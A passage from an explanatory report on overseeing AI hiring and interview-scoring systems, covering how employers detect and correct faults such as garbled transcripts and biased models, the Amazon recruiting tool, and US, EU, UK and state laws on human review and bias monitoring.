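All three can stay steady while selection gets worse. If a call centre moves its simple enquiries to a chatbot and leaves staff with the difficult ones, the same kinds of people may apply and get the same scores, but the scores may no longer predict who can do the job. To detect this, someone has to notice that the job has changed or wait to see how new hires perform.

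Employers need to retest a system when its provider updates it, even if the product keeps its name. Webster compared a fast and a slow version of Gemini, and the slow one rated the same underqualified CV nearly 30 points lower on average. With a cut-off of 60, switching from the fast version to the slow one could lead an employer to reject many people whom the fast one would have advanced.

To test an update, the technician can score the fixed set twice with the old version and once with the new one. If 6 of 200 applicants cross the cut-off between the two old runs and 30 do with the new version, the update has changed more decisions than the system's usual variation does. If all scores have moved by the same amount, adjusting the cut-off restores the old decisions. If the order of applicants has changed, the employer needs to repeat the test with candidates known to be better, because its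 evidence about past hires comes from the old version's choices.

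## What can overseers do once they find a fault?

An overseer who finds a fault can change the outcome for one applicant, for everyone who applied for certain jobs, or for everyone the system has scored. Faas and colleagues mention overwriting a decision, changing the system's input and passing the problem to someone else, but employers also have more drastic options. The table lists the main options, roughly in order of how many applicants they affect, starting with the fewest. The times are rough estimates for the interview-scoring system.

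| Intervention | Who can usually do it | Time and cost | New errors it can bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score and assess afresh | Hiring manager | Minutes per applicant | The manager's own bias or leniency |
| Repeat the interview | Hiring manager, if the applicant agrees | Days, and more of the applicant's time | Practice with the questions, or the same fault again |
| Correct the data | Hiring manager or HR | Minutes, once someone notices | Help only for people who spot their error |
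| Move the cut-off | Employer | Immediate, but more interviews | More unsuitable people advance |
| Remove an input | Employer for a setting, provider for a trained model | Hours for a rule, months for a model | Other inputs take its place |
| Limit the system to certain jobs | Employer | Same day, with manual screening for other jobs | Different standards for different jobs |
| Suspend it | Technician or compliance officer | Same day, with manual screening for everyone | Rushed or inconsistent human judgements |
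| Re-score past applicants | Usually the provider, at the employer's request | Days, if the recordings still exist | Some people pass by luck |
| Retrain it | Provider | Weeks or months | Changes to scores that were right |
| Replace it | Employer | Months | Faults that nobody knows yet |

Gaube and colleagues point out that whether an intervention is feasible depends on how often people need it, how much effort and money it takes, how urgent it is, and how much harm a wrong intervention or none at all could do. A manager can easily ignore one faulty score a week, but if she has to ignore 60, she needs someone to repair the system.

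### Helping one applicant

Correcting the data works best for factual mistakes, such as a licence that the parser missed. Someone fixes the record and runs the score again. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 includes a right to have data corrected, according to a National Law Review overview of AI in employment. Correction doesn't help when the data are accurate but the software misjudges the applicant.

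A fresh assessment can handle both problems, but the manager may score on a different scale from the software. Suppose her ratings average 5 points higher. An applicant she reassesses can then pass a cut-off of 60 with answers that the software would have scored at 55, while equally good applicants she doesn't reassess stay rejected. She could check for this by rating 20 or 30 interviews with accurate transcripts before looking at the software's scores for them.

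If the interview is repeated, the applicant can still be scored on the same scale as everyone else. But repeating it is fair only if the questions are new, and useful only if the cause of the fault is gone.

### Changing the system for many applicants

**Moving the cut-off** is quick but a poor remedy for a fault that affects only some people. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants in each group, a 2.7-point deduction cut non-native speakers' selection rate from 30% to 24%. Lowering the cut-off by 2.7 points for everyone would advance the 60 or so non-native speakers who had lost their place, but also about 65 native speakers whom the fault had not affected. The employer would have 23% more people to interview, and the impact ratio would rise only from 0.80 to 0.82. Someone who lost 27 points to a garbled transcript would probably still be rejected.

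Overseers can **limit the system** to the uses where it works. In a radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, a committee restricts an AI tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports the fault to the vendor. An employer could likewise switch off a model for the positions where it has an unexplained disparity and keep it for the rest. Those positions would then depend on manual screening, which could have the same disparity or a larger one.

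Suspending the system altogether means people have to watch every recording. If 2,000 people a month each record a 10-minute interview, that takes 333 hours, or about two full-time jobs. If the fault affects only 80 recordings, withholding scores from just those reduces the work to about 13 hours. But this is possible only when the technician knows which recordings are affected.

Retraining takes longer and can fail to fix the cause. If the transcription module produces wrong words, retraining the evaluation module does not correct them. If the training data consists of past scores or rejections, retraining could even make the evaluation module associate garbled text with weak applicants.

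### Amazon's recruiting tool

Removing an input is simple when it is a hand-written rule, like Adecco's distance modifier, but much harder when a model has learned from thousands of overlapping details. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reports that Amazon tried this and eventually gave up on the system. His account relies on five people who spoke anonymously.

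In 2014, Amazon began building a hiring tool to rate candidates from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past CVs, most of which came from men. By 2015, the company had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

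Amazon edited the models to treat terms such as "women's" neutrally, but this could not guarantee that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. For example, they also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured", and an overseer can't delete every verb that men use slightly more often.

The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random, so the case doesn't show whether Amazon would have withdrawn an accurate but biased tool. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017, but kept a much reduced version of the tool for chores such as removing duplicate profiles.

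Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that the recruiters had looked at its recommendations. If those recommendations influenced them, shutting the tool down did not help the candidates it had already ranked too low. Dastin mentions no attempt to find those candidates.

### From one garbled transcript to a re-scoring

Suppose that a warning about transcription errors leads the hiring manager to open the file of an applicant who scored 48. The recording sounds clear, but the transcript is nonsense. She judges that the answers merit about 75 and invites the applicant. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

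If she stops there, she has helped one person. If she reports the file to the technician, with the recording and a few of the wrong sentences, they can look for others:

1. The technician runs the recording through the current version of the transcription module and the previous one. The old version transcribes it correctly, so an update on 1 March probably caused the fault.
2. The file's log shows that the applicant used a particular type of phone. Two other garbled transcripts came from the same type.
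3. The technician searches the logs and finds 80 recordings from these phones among March's 2,000 applicants. The system has rejected 76 of the 80.
4. The technician stops the software from scoring recordings from these phones and holds any rejections that the employer has not yet sent. Scoring continues for everyone else. If the cause were still unknown, stopping the whole module would be safer.
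5. The provider transcribes the 80 recordings with the old version and scores them again. Of the 76 rejected applicants, 20 now reach the cut-off.
6. The technician tells the manager which files have changed and the compliance officer what happened. The manager invites the 20, including the one she had already found.

If the manager had overridden only that one score, 19 people would have stayed rejected in March. At the same rate, the fault would have caused another 100 people to be rejected by the end of August. She probably would not have found them, because garbled transcripts put people near the bottom of the list.

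The technician also has to keep the manager informed. If the technician finds the fault first but doesn't tell the manager, the manager may keep relying on bad scores until the repair is ready. And if she reports three files and never hears what became of them, she may stop reporting.

The search can be too narrow, since another type of phone might have the same problem. If the technician checks 100 random files from the other 1,920 applicants and finds no garbled transcripts, they can be 95% confident that the fault affects less than about 3% of them, which could still be 58 people. Re-scoring all 2,000 recordings would be more thorough if the provider can do it cheaply.

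Re-scoring can introduce new errors when scores vary between runs. An applicant whose scores average 57 with a standard deviation of 3 points has a 16% chance of reaching a cut-off of 60 in one run, but a 29% chance of reaching it in at least one of two. Giving rejected applicants the better of two scores therefore favours them over people who were scored once. Replacing the faulty score with the new one avoids this. Some people who advanced because of the fault may then fall below the cut-off, and the employer has to decide whether to withdraw their invitations. Letting them continue requires a few extra interviews.

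The later a correction comes, the less it can achieve. If the employer holds the rejections for a week, the 20 people can still compete with everyone else for the jobs. If it has already filled the jobs, it can only apologise and consider them for the next vacancy.

### What the employer needs from the provider

Most of these steps depend on the software supplier. An employer can usually change its own cut-off or stop using a score, but the supplier holds the model, the code and the training data. The supplier may also serve hundreds of other employers with the same model, so a change for one could alter the others' results. Gaube and colleagues note that effective intervention requires knowing how the system's parts and suppliers are connected. For example, the firm that sold the scoring system may rent the transcription module from another company.

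No US federal law excuses an employer from liability for discrimination because a vendor made or influenced the decision, according to the National Law Review. Few contracts make the vendor cover the full cost of a discrimination lawsuit. Vendors can face claims too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job seeker alleged that Workday's software had discriminated against older applicants. In July 2024, a court let his claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, but did not decide whether the software discriminated.

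An employer needs to agree on its powers with the system's provider before anything goes wrong. The contract could require the provider to announce every update, including updates to parts it buys from others, and let the employer return to the previous version. It could also set a deadline for investigating reports and require the provider to re-score past applicants on request. The employer should be able to suspend the system without breaking a minimum-use clause, and get its records back if it changes provider.

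The logs have to let someone reconstruct each decision. For the interview system, this means keeping:

- the recording, the transcript and any corrections to it
- the version of each module, with the date and time it ran
- the estimated word error rate and technical details such as the device
- the score, the cut-off in force and the result
- any override, with the reason and the name of the person who made it

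The technician needed the version numbers to link the fault to the March update, and re-scoring the applicants required the recordings. For air traffic control, Gaube and colleagues similarly suggest logging the intermediate steps behind a predicted flight path, such as wind estimates, so that experts can trace why it was wrong. They also suggest using tools that replay incidents.

Keeping recordings for longer also creates a privacy risk, so the employer needs a fixed date for deleting them. In the US, the employer must also follow a general federal rule on retaining employment records. The National Law Review notes that the EEOC plans to withdraw its selection guidelines and their record-keeping requirements, but not this rule.

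### From a gap on a dashboard to individual applicants

Now suppose the technician starts with the totals. The dashboard shows that 30% of native speakers and 24% of non-native speakers advance, and nobody has reported a garbled transcript. Sending the manager the files of all 760 rejected non-native speakers would achieve little, because she cannot tell from a video whether an applicant deserves a score of 55 or 58.

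The technician first has to find the step that causes the gap. They can compare the groups' pass rates for each vacancy and at each stage. If the gap appears only after the interview score, transcription is an obvious possible cause. To test it, they can have people transcribe 50 recordings from each group, then have the software score the new transcripts.

This test needs far fewer applicants than a comparison of selection rates, because it compares two scores for the same person. If the score changes have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average change for 50 people has a standard error of 0.7 points. A rise of 2.7 points for non-native speakers would be almost four standard errors from zero. If native speakers' scores stay the same, the technician has found the cause.

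Overseers can then work out whose result might change. If the fault took 2.7 points off an applicant's score, it can have made them miss the cut-off only if they scored less than 2.7 points below the cut-off. About 125 of the 1,460 rejected applicants, counting both groups, are in that range. Correcting their transcripts and scoring them again would identify the people who should have advanced. In practice, some people would lose more points than others, so the technician would need a wider range. An 8-point range would include about 390 applicants.

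If correcting the transcripts leaves the gap unchanged, the cause could be another part of the system or a real difference in qualifications. The technician then has no list of wrongly rejected people to give the manager. The next step is to test the other parts and ask whether the job requires what the system scores highly.

### Why US employers cannot simply adjust one group's scores

Adding 2.7 points to every non-native speaker's score would be much faster than correcting transcripts, but in the US it could be illegal. In 1991 Congress added section 703(l) to Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. It forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (EEOC, *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*). First language is not on the list, but it is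 closely linked to national origin. Lowering the cut-off only for women, as in the earlier example with 200 men and 100 women, would clearly break the rule if the score counts as an employment test.

The ban rules out within-group scoring, which ranks people only against members of their own group. The National Academies described a job referral system in which a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with a raw score of 327 both received a score of 70%, which gave them the same place in the queue.

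Cancelling everyone's results can be illegal too. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the Supreme Court (2009) considered two promotion exams for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. On the captain exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black candidates and 37.5% of Hispanic candidates. On the lieutenant exam, the pass rates were 58.1% for white, 31.6% for Black and 20% for Hispanic candidates. The city discarded the results, and 18 firefighters who had passed, 17 white and one Hispanic, sued.

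They won five to four. The Court held that the city had made its decision because of race. An employer may make such a decision to avoid liability for disparate impact only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. (A practice has a disparate impact if it puts one group at a disadvantage, even unintentionally.) Failing the four-fifths rule is not enough without strong evidence that the test was unrelated to the job, or that the employer had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact.

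New Haven had little such evidence, partly because it had not looked for it. Its contract with the testing company provided for a technical report on the exams' validity, but the city never asked for the report.

The Court also rejected two ways of changing the outcome after the exam. Grouping similar scores and treating them as equal would have made some minority candidates eligible, but doing this after seeing the results, to make minority scores appear higher, would have broken the 1991 ban. Giving the oral exam more weight could well have broken it too.

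Employers still have several remedies. The Court said that a disparity as large as New Haven's obliged the city to take a hard look at the exams, so a gap on a dashboard is a legitimate reason to investigate. Employers may also consider, before they use a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. They can also correct a mistake for everyone it affects. New Haven's testing company threw out at least one faulty question and gave every candidate credit for it, which the Court mentioned without criticism.

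The federal government now takes a stricter view. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, treats even race-neutral changes as intentional discrimination if they are meant to alter the racial balance. On that view, lowering the cut-off for everyone could be unlawful if the employer did it to advance more people from one group. The opinion is not a statute or a court ruling, as the National Law Review points out, and private plaintiffs can still sue over disparate impact.

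Employers can face a lawsuit whether they keep a disputed result or discard it. According to the official summary of the Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano*, they have some protection if they keep it. If New Haven had kept the results and faced a disparate impact claim, it could have defended itself with strong evidence that discarding them would have been intentional discrimination.

Voluntary affirmative action plans are unlikely to get employers around the ban on adjusting scores. Supreme Court rulings from 1979 and 1987 that allow some of these plans still apply, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), but both predate the ban. In June 2026, the EEOC also withdrew the guidelines that employers could cite in defence of such plans.

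The safest course for the interview system is to choose files for correction by their transcription errors or their distance from the cut-off, regardless of the applicant's first language. The technician should record the evidence of the fault before anyone changes a result. Even if most of the applicants who then advance are non-native speakers, the employer will have corrected the software's errors in each file without giving anyone points for belonging to a group.

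## What does the law require: individual review, monitoring or both?

US law limits what an employer may do about a disparity, but whether anyone has to look for one depends largely on where the applicant lives. Some laws let a rejected applicant ask for a person to reconsider the decision. Others require statistics on the system's results, or make those statistics important in court. This was the position in December 2026:

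| Law | Applies to hiring | Individual review | Aggregate monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | From 2 December 2027 | Overseers must be able to override any output | Employers must monitor the system, following the provider's instructions |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Now | A person must take part in significant decisions or, under some exceptions, be available on request | None |
| UK rules on automated decisions | Now | On request, after a fully automated decision | None |
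| Colorado SB 26-189 | From 1 January 2027 | On request after a rejection, if commercially reasonable | None |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Now | None | Annual audit of selection rates by race and sex |
| California privacy rules | From 1 January 2027 | An opt-out or an appeal to a person, with exceptions | Not required, but one exception depends on the system not discriminating |
| California civil rights rules | Now | None | Not required, but testing counts as evidence |
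| US federal disparate impact law | Now | None | Not required, but claims rest on totals |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, treats recruitment software as high-risk and provides for both individual review and monitoring. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites, among other reasons, delays to the technical standards and to the national bodies meant to check compliance.

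Many systems will be exempt from the duties even then. If a system was on the market or in use before 2 December 2027, the Act will apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If retraining the model counted as a significant change, an employer with an older system could have a reason to delay fixing it.

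The Act divides the work between provider and employer. Under Article 14, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the amendments marked, the provider must supply a system that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
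- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
- stop the system

This covers a hiring manager who ignores a score and a technician who stops the evaluation module. But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to look at each applicant. The Act requires people to verify individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where at least two people must normally confirm each match.

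Under Article 26, the employer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system and tell applicants that the system is in use. If the employer has reason to think that the system may endanger people's fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

The monitoring duty is weaker than it sounds, because employers monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes. The instructions must describe the system's performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". If they give only average transcription accuracy, a technician could follow them exactly without ever comparing accuracy for native and non-native speakers.

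Employers that control the system's logs must keep them for at least six months. That may be too short for a slow investigation. If an update garbles some transcripts in March and nobody notices until October, the logs for the first affected applicants could already be gone.

The Omnibus removes one obstacle to monitoring. Ethnicity is among the "special categories" of personal data that EU law protects most strictly, and the Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems process such data to find and correct bias. Employers may now do so too, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias, and they may not pass it to anyone else, so an employer that knows applicants' ethnicity could not send it to the provider that holds the model.

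### Two problems with enforcing Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act is unusual in naming a psychological bias, automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier see two problems with enforcing this provision.

The first difficulty is proving that automation bias occurred. Suppose a hiring manager left a wrong score of 48 unchanged. She may have trusted the software too much, or she may have watched the video and agreed with the score. A single decision is rarely enough to show which happened, and a legal case often concerns only one or a few decisions. Repeating the manager's work as an experiment would probably cost too much, and nobody has yet developed a standard test for automation bias that courts could use.

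Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who examine the overseers' working conditions, including what they knew about automation bias and how long they spent on each decision. If the logs show that the manager approved 300 scores in ten minutes, she spent an average of two seconds on each. That would be good evidence of poor oversight, but it comes from looking at all 300 decisions together.

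The second problem is knowing the right outcome. To show that the software misled an overseer, someone has to know what an unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier return to the hypothetical provider that defines fairness as a selection rate of at least 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test, but the employer may still consider the process fair. (With one more woman invited, the rates would have been equal.)

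In their view, the provider's threshold does not bind the employer's overseer, who should apply EU non-discrimination law instead. That law sets no numerical threshold, and courts have relied more on context and intuition than on statistics to decide what counts as discrimination. The provider, the employer and a judge could therefore disagree about the correct result in a case, and automation bias is hard to prove without an agreed correct result.

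Another problem with the Act is that Article 14 mentions automation bias only among the provider's obligations, even though the employer controls workload, time pressure and training, which all affect this bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that employers share the duty to address it, because Article 26 requires them to appoint competent and well-supported overseers.

Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers will simply add a notice about automation bias to the instructions. They want the technical standards for the Act to refer to current research on what reduces the bias. The experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues suggests that a notice would achieve little, since professionals who had been warned about a discriminatory model followed it as readily as a fair one.

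### Decisions that need a person: the GDPR and UK law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to hiring. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. One exception is when the applicant has explicitly consented, but the employer must still let them ask for a person to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

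Article 22 may apply to hiring even when a manager makes the final choice. Employers often assume it doesn't, which became riskier after the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use. As Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment, Article 22 can apply if the final decision rested decisively on the automated one before it, even if a person had real power to decide differently.

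The company in the example, which opens 500 of 10,000 files, rejects the other 9,500 applicants on the score alone. If courts apply the SCHUFA test to hiring, those rejections would probably count as automated decisions, even though a manager picked the people to invite. The case is much less clear when a recruiter reads every file and treats the score as one factor. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the GDPR doesn't specify exactly how much a person has to contribute, and that an outsider can rarely prove that a person really made the decision.

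An employer can therefore give the overseer the tools, training and authority that the AI Act requires and still break Article 22, because compliance with Article 22 depends on what actually determined the decision.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a similar view of what counts as real involvement. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as meaningful if it improves the quality of decisions rather than being a formality. It lists several mistaken assumptions, including that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it, that systems will pass unusual cases to people, and that operators feel free to disagree with the software. Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to treat the system as if it were deciding alone.

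The paper is not legal guidance, and it deliberately focuses on real-time oversight, which the EDPS considers the most consequential kind because an operator can still prevent harm. This is true of a garbled transcript, which an operator can catch before it affects the decision. But an operator who checks one score at a time would miss a small deduction from every non-native speaker's score, even if the operator's involvement in each decision was meaningful.

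The UK has moved away from the EU's approach. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with rules that came into force in February 2026. Employers may now make most of their significant decisions about applicants by software alone, but they must tell applicants about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on special categories of data, such as health or ethnicity.

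Under the UK rules, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't list what a reviewer has to do, but anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The involvement of the managers the ICO found rubber-stamping low scores probably wouldn't count as meaningful. Their employers could then owe these safeguards to every rejected applicant while believing they made no automated decisions.

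### Colorado: review on request

Colorado's new law defines review more precisely than the AI Act or the GDPR. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace a broader state AI law that had not yet taken effect. The new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

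The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that "materially influences" a decision, for instance by scoring or ranking people. It therefore applies even if a manager makes the final choice, as long as the score was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. Within 30 days of a rejection, the employer must explain in plain language what part the software played. The applicant can then ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The reviewer must:

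- have authority to approve, change or override the decision
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training for the task
- not default to the system's output
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limits, types of input and main factors

In the interview example, the primary evidence would presumably be the recording, not the transcript.

Employers have to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. The act's separate right to have data corrected does not cover scores or predictions, so only human review could address a score of 48 that should have been 75.

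Review on request also reaches few of the people whom the software wrongly rejects. Suppose that a system turns down 9,000 applicants, 200 of them by mistake, and that 2% ask for a review. If people with a good case are no more likely to ask, the reviewers will see 180 files and about four of the mistakes. At ten minutes a recording, the reviews would take 30 hours. Reviewers would see more of the mistakes if applicants could tell when something had gone wrong, which is partly the purpose of the explanation.

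The act doesn't require employers to compare groups or count how often reviewers change a decision. Providers must supply instructions for monitoring "where applicable" and announce important updates, and both providers and employers must keep relevant records for three years. A technician could use these records to trace a fault to a new version, but the act doesn't require anyone to do so.

Applicants cannot sue under the act itself. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a first-time offender 60 days to correct a violation that can be corrected. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post.

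### New York City: published totals

Under New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, an employer or employment agency may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The employer or agency must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The department has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

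The audit reports selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It doesn't cover age or disability, and it doesn't test whether the tool can recognise a suitable applicant. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though doing so would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue under other laws. The law also gives rejected applicants no right to have a person review their application.

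Few employers seem to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition. The title refers to the fact that an applicant cannot tell these cases from a violation. By early November 2024, 116 audits had been found.

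Under the city's rules, a tool meets the definition only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose managers look at scores alongside CVs can therefore argue that it needs no audit. Adding a person to the process may remove the duty to monitor, even if that person almost always follows the software. Article 22 of the GDPR creates a similar incentive, because a person's involvement can remove the right to review.

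The city has done little to test such arguments. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The criticisms included poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that, among 32 companies, the department had found one instance of possible non-compliance, while the Comptroller's team found 17.

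The Comptroller made 13 recommendations in the December 2025 audit, and the department agreed to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. But if the department cannot tell that an employer uses a tool, the threat of a fine gives that employer little reason to publish anything.

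### California, Illinois and Connecticut

California has two sets of rules, one of which lets employers choose between individual review and monitoring. The state's privacy regulations require larger businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions to notify people and, in principle, let them opt out. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

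An employer does not have to offer the opt-out in hiring if it lets applicants appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. It is also exempt if it uses the technology only to assess people's ability to do the job, provided that the technology works for this purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The employer could hardly be confident that the technology does not unlawfully discriminate without checking results over many applicants.

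These California privacy rules apply only where technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Colorado's definition is similar, but it describes what a rejected applicant can ask for, whereas a California employer that already has such a reviewer falls outside the rules.

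California's civil rights regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, apply whether or not a person makes the final decision. They forbid employers to use automated systems that discriminate, and require them to keep the related records for four years. They don't make bias testing compulsory. But if an applicant sues, a court can consider whether the employer tested the system, how recent and thorough the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. An employer that found a disparity and ignored it may be in a worse position than its test report alone would suggest. (Another Californian measure, SB 947, concerns discipline and dismissal, not hiring.)

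An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect from 1 January 2026, requires employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibits discriminatory use (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The ban covers discriminatory effects as well as intentions, and specifically forbids using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. A rule like Adecco's distance modifier would therefore need careful review in Illinois.

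Since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut cannot use AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, calls this the strictest employer-liability provision in any US state, but Colorado's act contains much the same rule. Neither provision requires employers to check anything, but both give them an incentive to check their software first, because they cannot escape liability by blaming it afterwards.

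### Why disparate impact claims rest on totals

The strongest legal reason for US employers to monitor aggregate results is disparate impact liability under Title VII, which is older than any of these AI laws. An applicant has to show that a particular practice disadvantages a protected group, but not that anyone intended this. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even if that defense succeeds, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused an equally good alternative with less impact.

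A single rejection cannot show a group disadvantage. In the example of the 2.7-point deduction, each of the 760 rejected non-native speakers has only about an 8% chance of having lost a place because of the deduction, so none could show from the totals alone that it was probably the reason for their rejection. But all of them can cite the gap between the selection rates, which are 30% for native speakers and 24% for non-native speakers. A claim based on that gap can therefore succeed even if individual complaints about wrong scores would probably fail.

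Aggregate figures have to measure the specific practice that the applicant challenges. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result does not excuse a test that disproportionately screened out Black candidates at an earlier stage. An employer that monitors only whom it hires could therefore miss an earlier disparity for which it is liable.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop relying on disparate impact when they enforce civil rights law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order does not affect private lawsuits.

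### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most important private case is against Workday, which supplies software to more than 11,500 organisations. The plaintiffs allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to go ahead as a collective action, which people must join individually. More than 15,000 have joined. In March 2026, she ruled that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a ruling that allowed the disparate impact claims.

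The plaintiffs also want the court to certify nationwide classes. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, they argue that Workday used the same screening architecture for all its customers, so a court can decide for everyone at once whether that architecture produces unequal outcomes.

Workday disputes this. On 10 November 2026 it opposed the classes, which it said could include millions of people, and asked the judge to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The case concerns three features. One compares CVs with job adverts, another measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for new jobs. Workday says that two companies built them using different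 training data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

This is a statistical problem as well as a legal one. If employers use different features with different settings, a total across all of them may hide disparities at some employers or show a disparity that exists at none of them, as combining jobs did in the earlier examples. Separate totals for each employer would avoid this, but many would be too small to show anything, and the plaintiffs would lose the single answer that a class action needs. Mills reports that the judge has scheduled a hearing for 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

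The age collective also depends on records of individual decisions. To belong to it, people must show that Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and Workday says there is no evidence that it did. Applicants can't tell from a rejection email, so someone may have to check the logs for each applicant, even though the case is about aggregate results.

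## Is individual review owed to applicants even where it catches few errors?

In the Colorado example, reviewers spend 30 hours on 180 requests and come across about four of the system's 200 mistakes. If reviews are valuable only for correcting errors, the employer should probably spend those hours looking for the faults that cause the errors. But several ethicists, lawyers and psychologists think people can benefit from a review even when it doesn't change the decision.

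### What a review offers besides a correct decision

Suppose an applicant scores 48 and the cut-off is 60. In a review, she can explain a gap in her career, correct a wrong date and ask someone responsible why her answers fell short. Aggregate monitoring may show, with an impact ratio of 0.95, that the system treats her group much like the others, but it gives her no chance to do any of these things.

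Research on procedural justice, which studies how people judge the fairness of a process, offers two explanations of why people want a say in decisions about them. Wang and colleagues describe these as control, because a say could change the result, and respect, because it shows that the decision-maker takes them seriously. Control does not seem to be the full explanation. In 1977, Folger found that having a say reduced people's sense of injustice even when it did not improve their outcome. Later research found that having a say makes a decision seem fairer even when it comes too late to change anything.

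Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) argue in *Better together?* that human involvement can itself make decisions fairer. Besides correcting bias, it provides a person whom the law can hold responsible, since software cannot be. It also allows for empathy. In their example, a teacher extends a struggling student's deadlines after learning that the student is caring for siblings. A recruiter could likewise learn that an applicant had left work to nurse a parent. But making allowances can conflict with holding everyone to the same standard, because another applicant with the same history may not have mentioned it.

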